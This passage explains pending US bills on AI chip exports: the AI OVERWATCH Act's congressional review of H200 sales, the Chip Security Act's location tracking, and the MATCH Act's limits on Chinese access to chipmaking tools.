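The AI OVERWATCH Act would affect the H200 most directly. It would still allow H200 sales, but the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, break the restrictions on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. Brian Mast, the House committee chair who released the licensing records, introduced the House version, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. Banks introduced a Senate version in April with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act.

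The House bill copies the procedure Congress has used to review arms sales since 1976. If the Commerce Department told Congress that it planned to let Tencent buy 50,000 H200s, both chambers would have 30 days to pass a resolution against the sale. The president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions and that none has ultimately blocked an arms sale. The notice could still matter, because Congress would learn of a doubtful buyer such as New Matrix before the chips shipped.

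The January version of the House bill was much tougher on existing sales. It would have cancelled every licence for H200-class chips and frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the US lead in AI. It would also have barred any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the bill's computing-power thresholds, so Nvidia could not have designed another product to fit just under the limits for the most advanced chips. Banks's July summary of the Senate version mentions neither the cancellation nor the freeze.

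The Chip Security Act deals mainly with chips that leave their approved location. Tracking could expose a server that had moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen, for example. Chipmakers have opposed the act, but Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, that the tracking was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited by Newsroom America. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software, Faisal reported.

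The MATCH Act would limit Chinese chipmakers' access to machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. If it worked, Huawei would find it harder to expand production, even if an export ban brought it more customers. US allies would have 150 days to align their rules.

According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the Banking Committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, one of the officials who approved the sales, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
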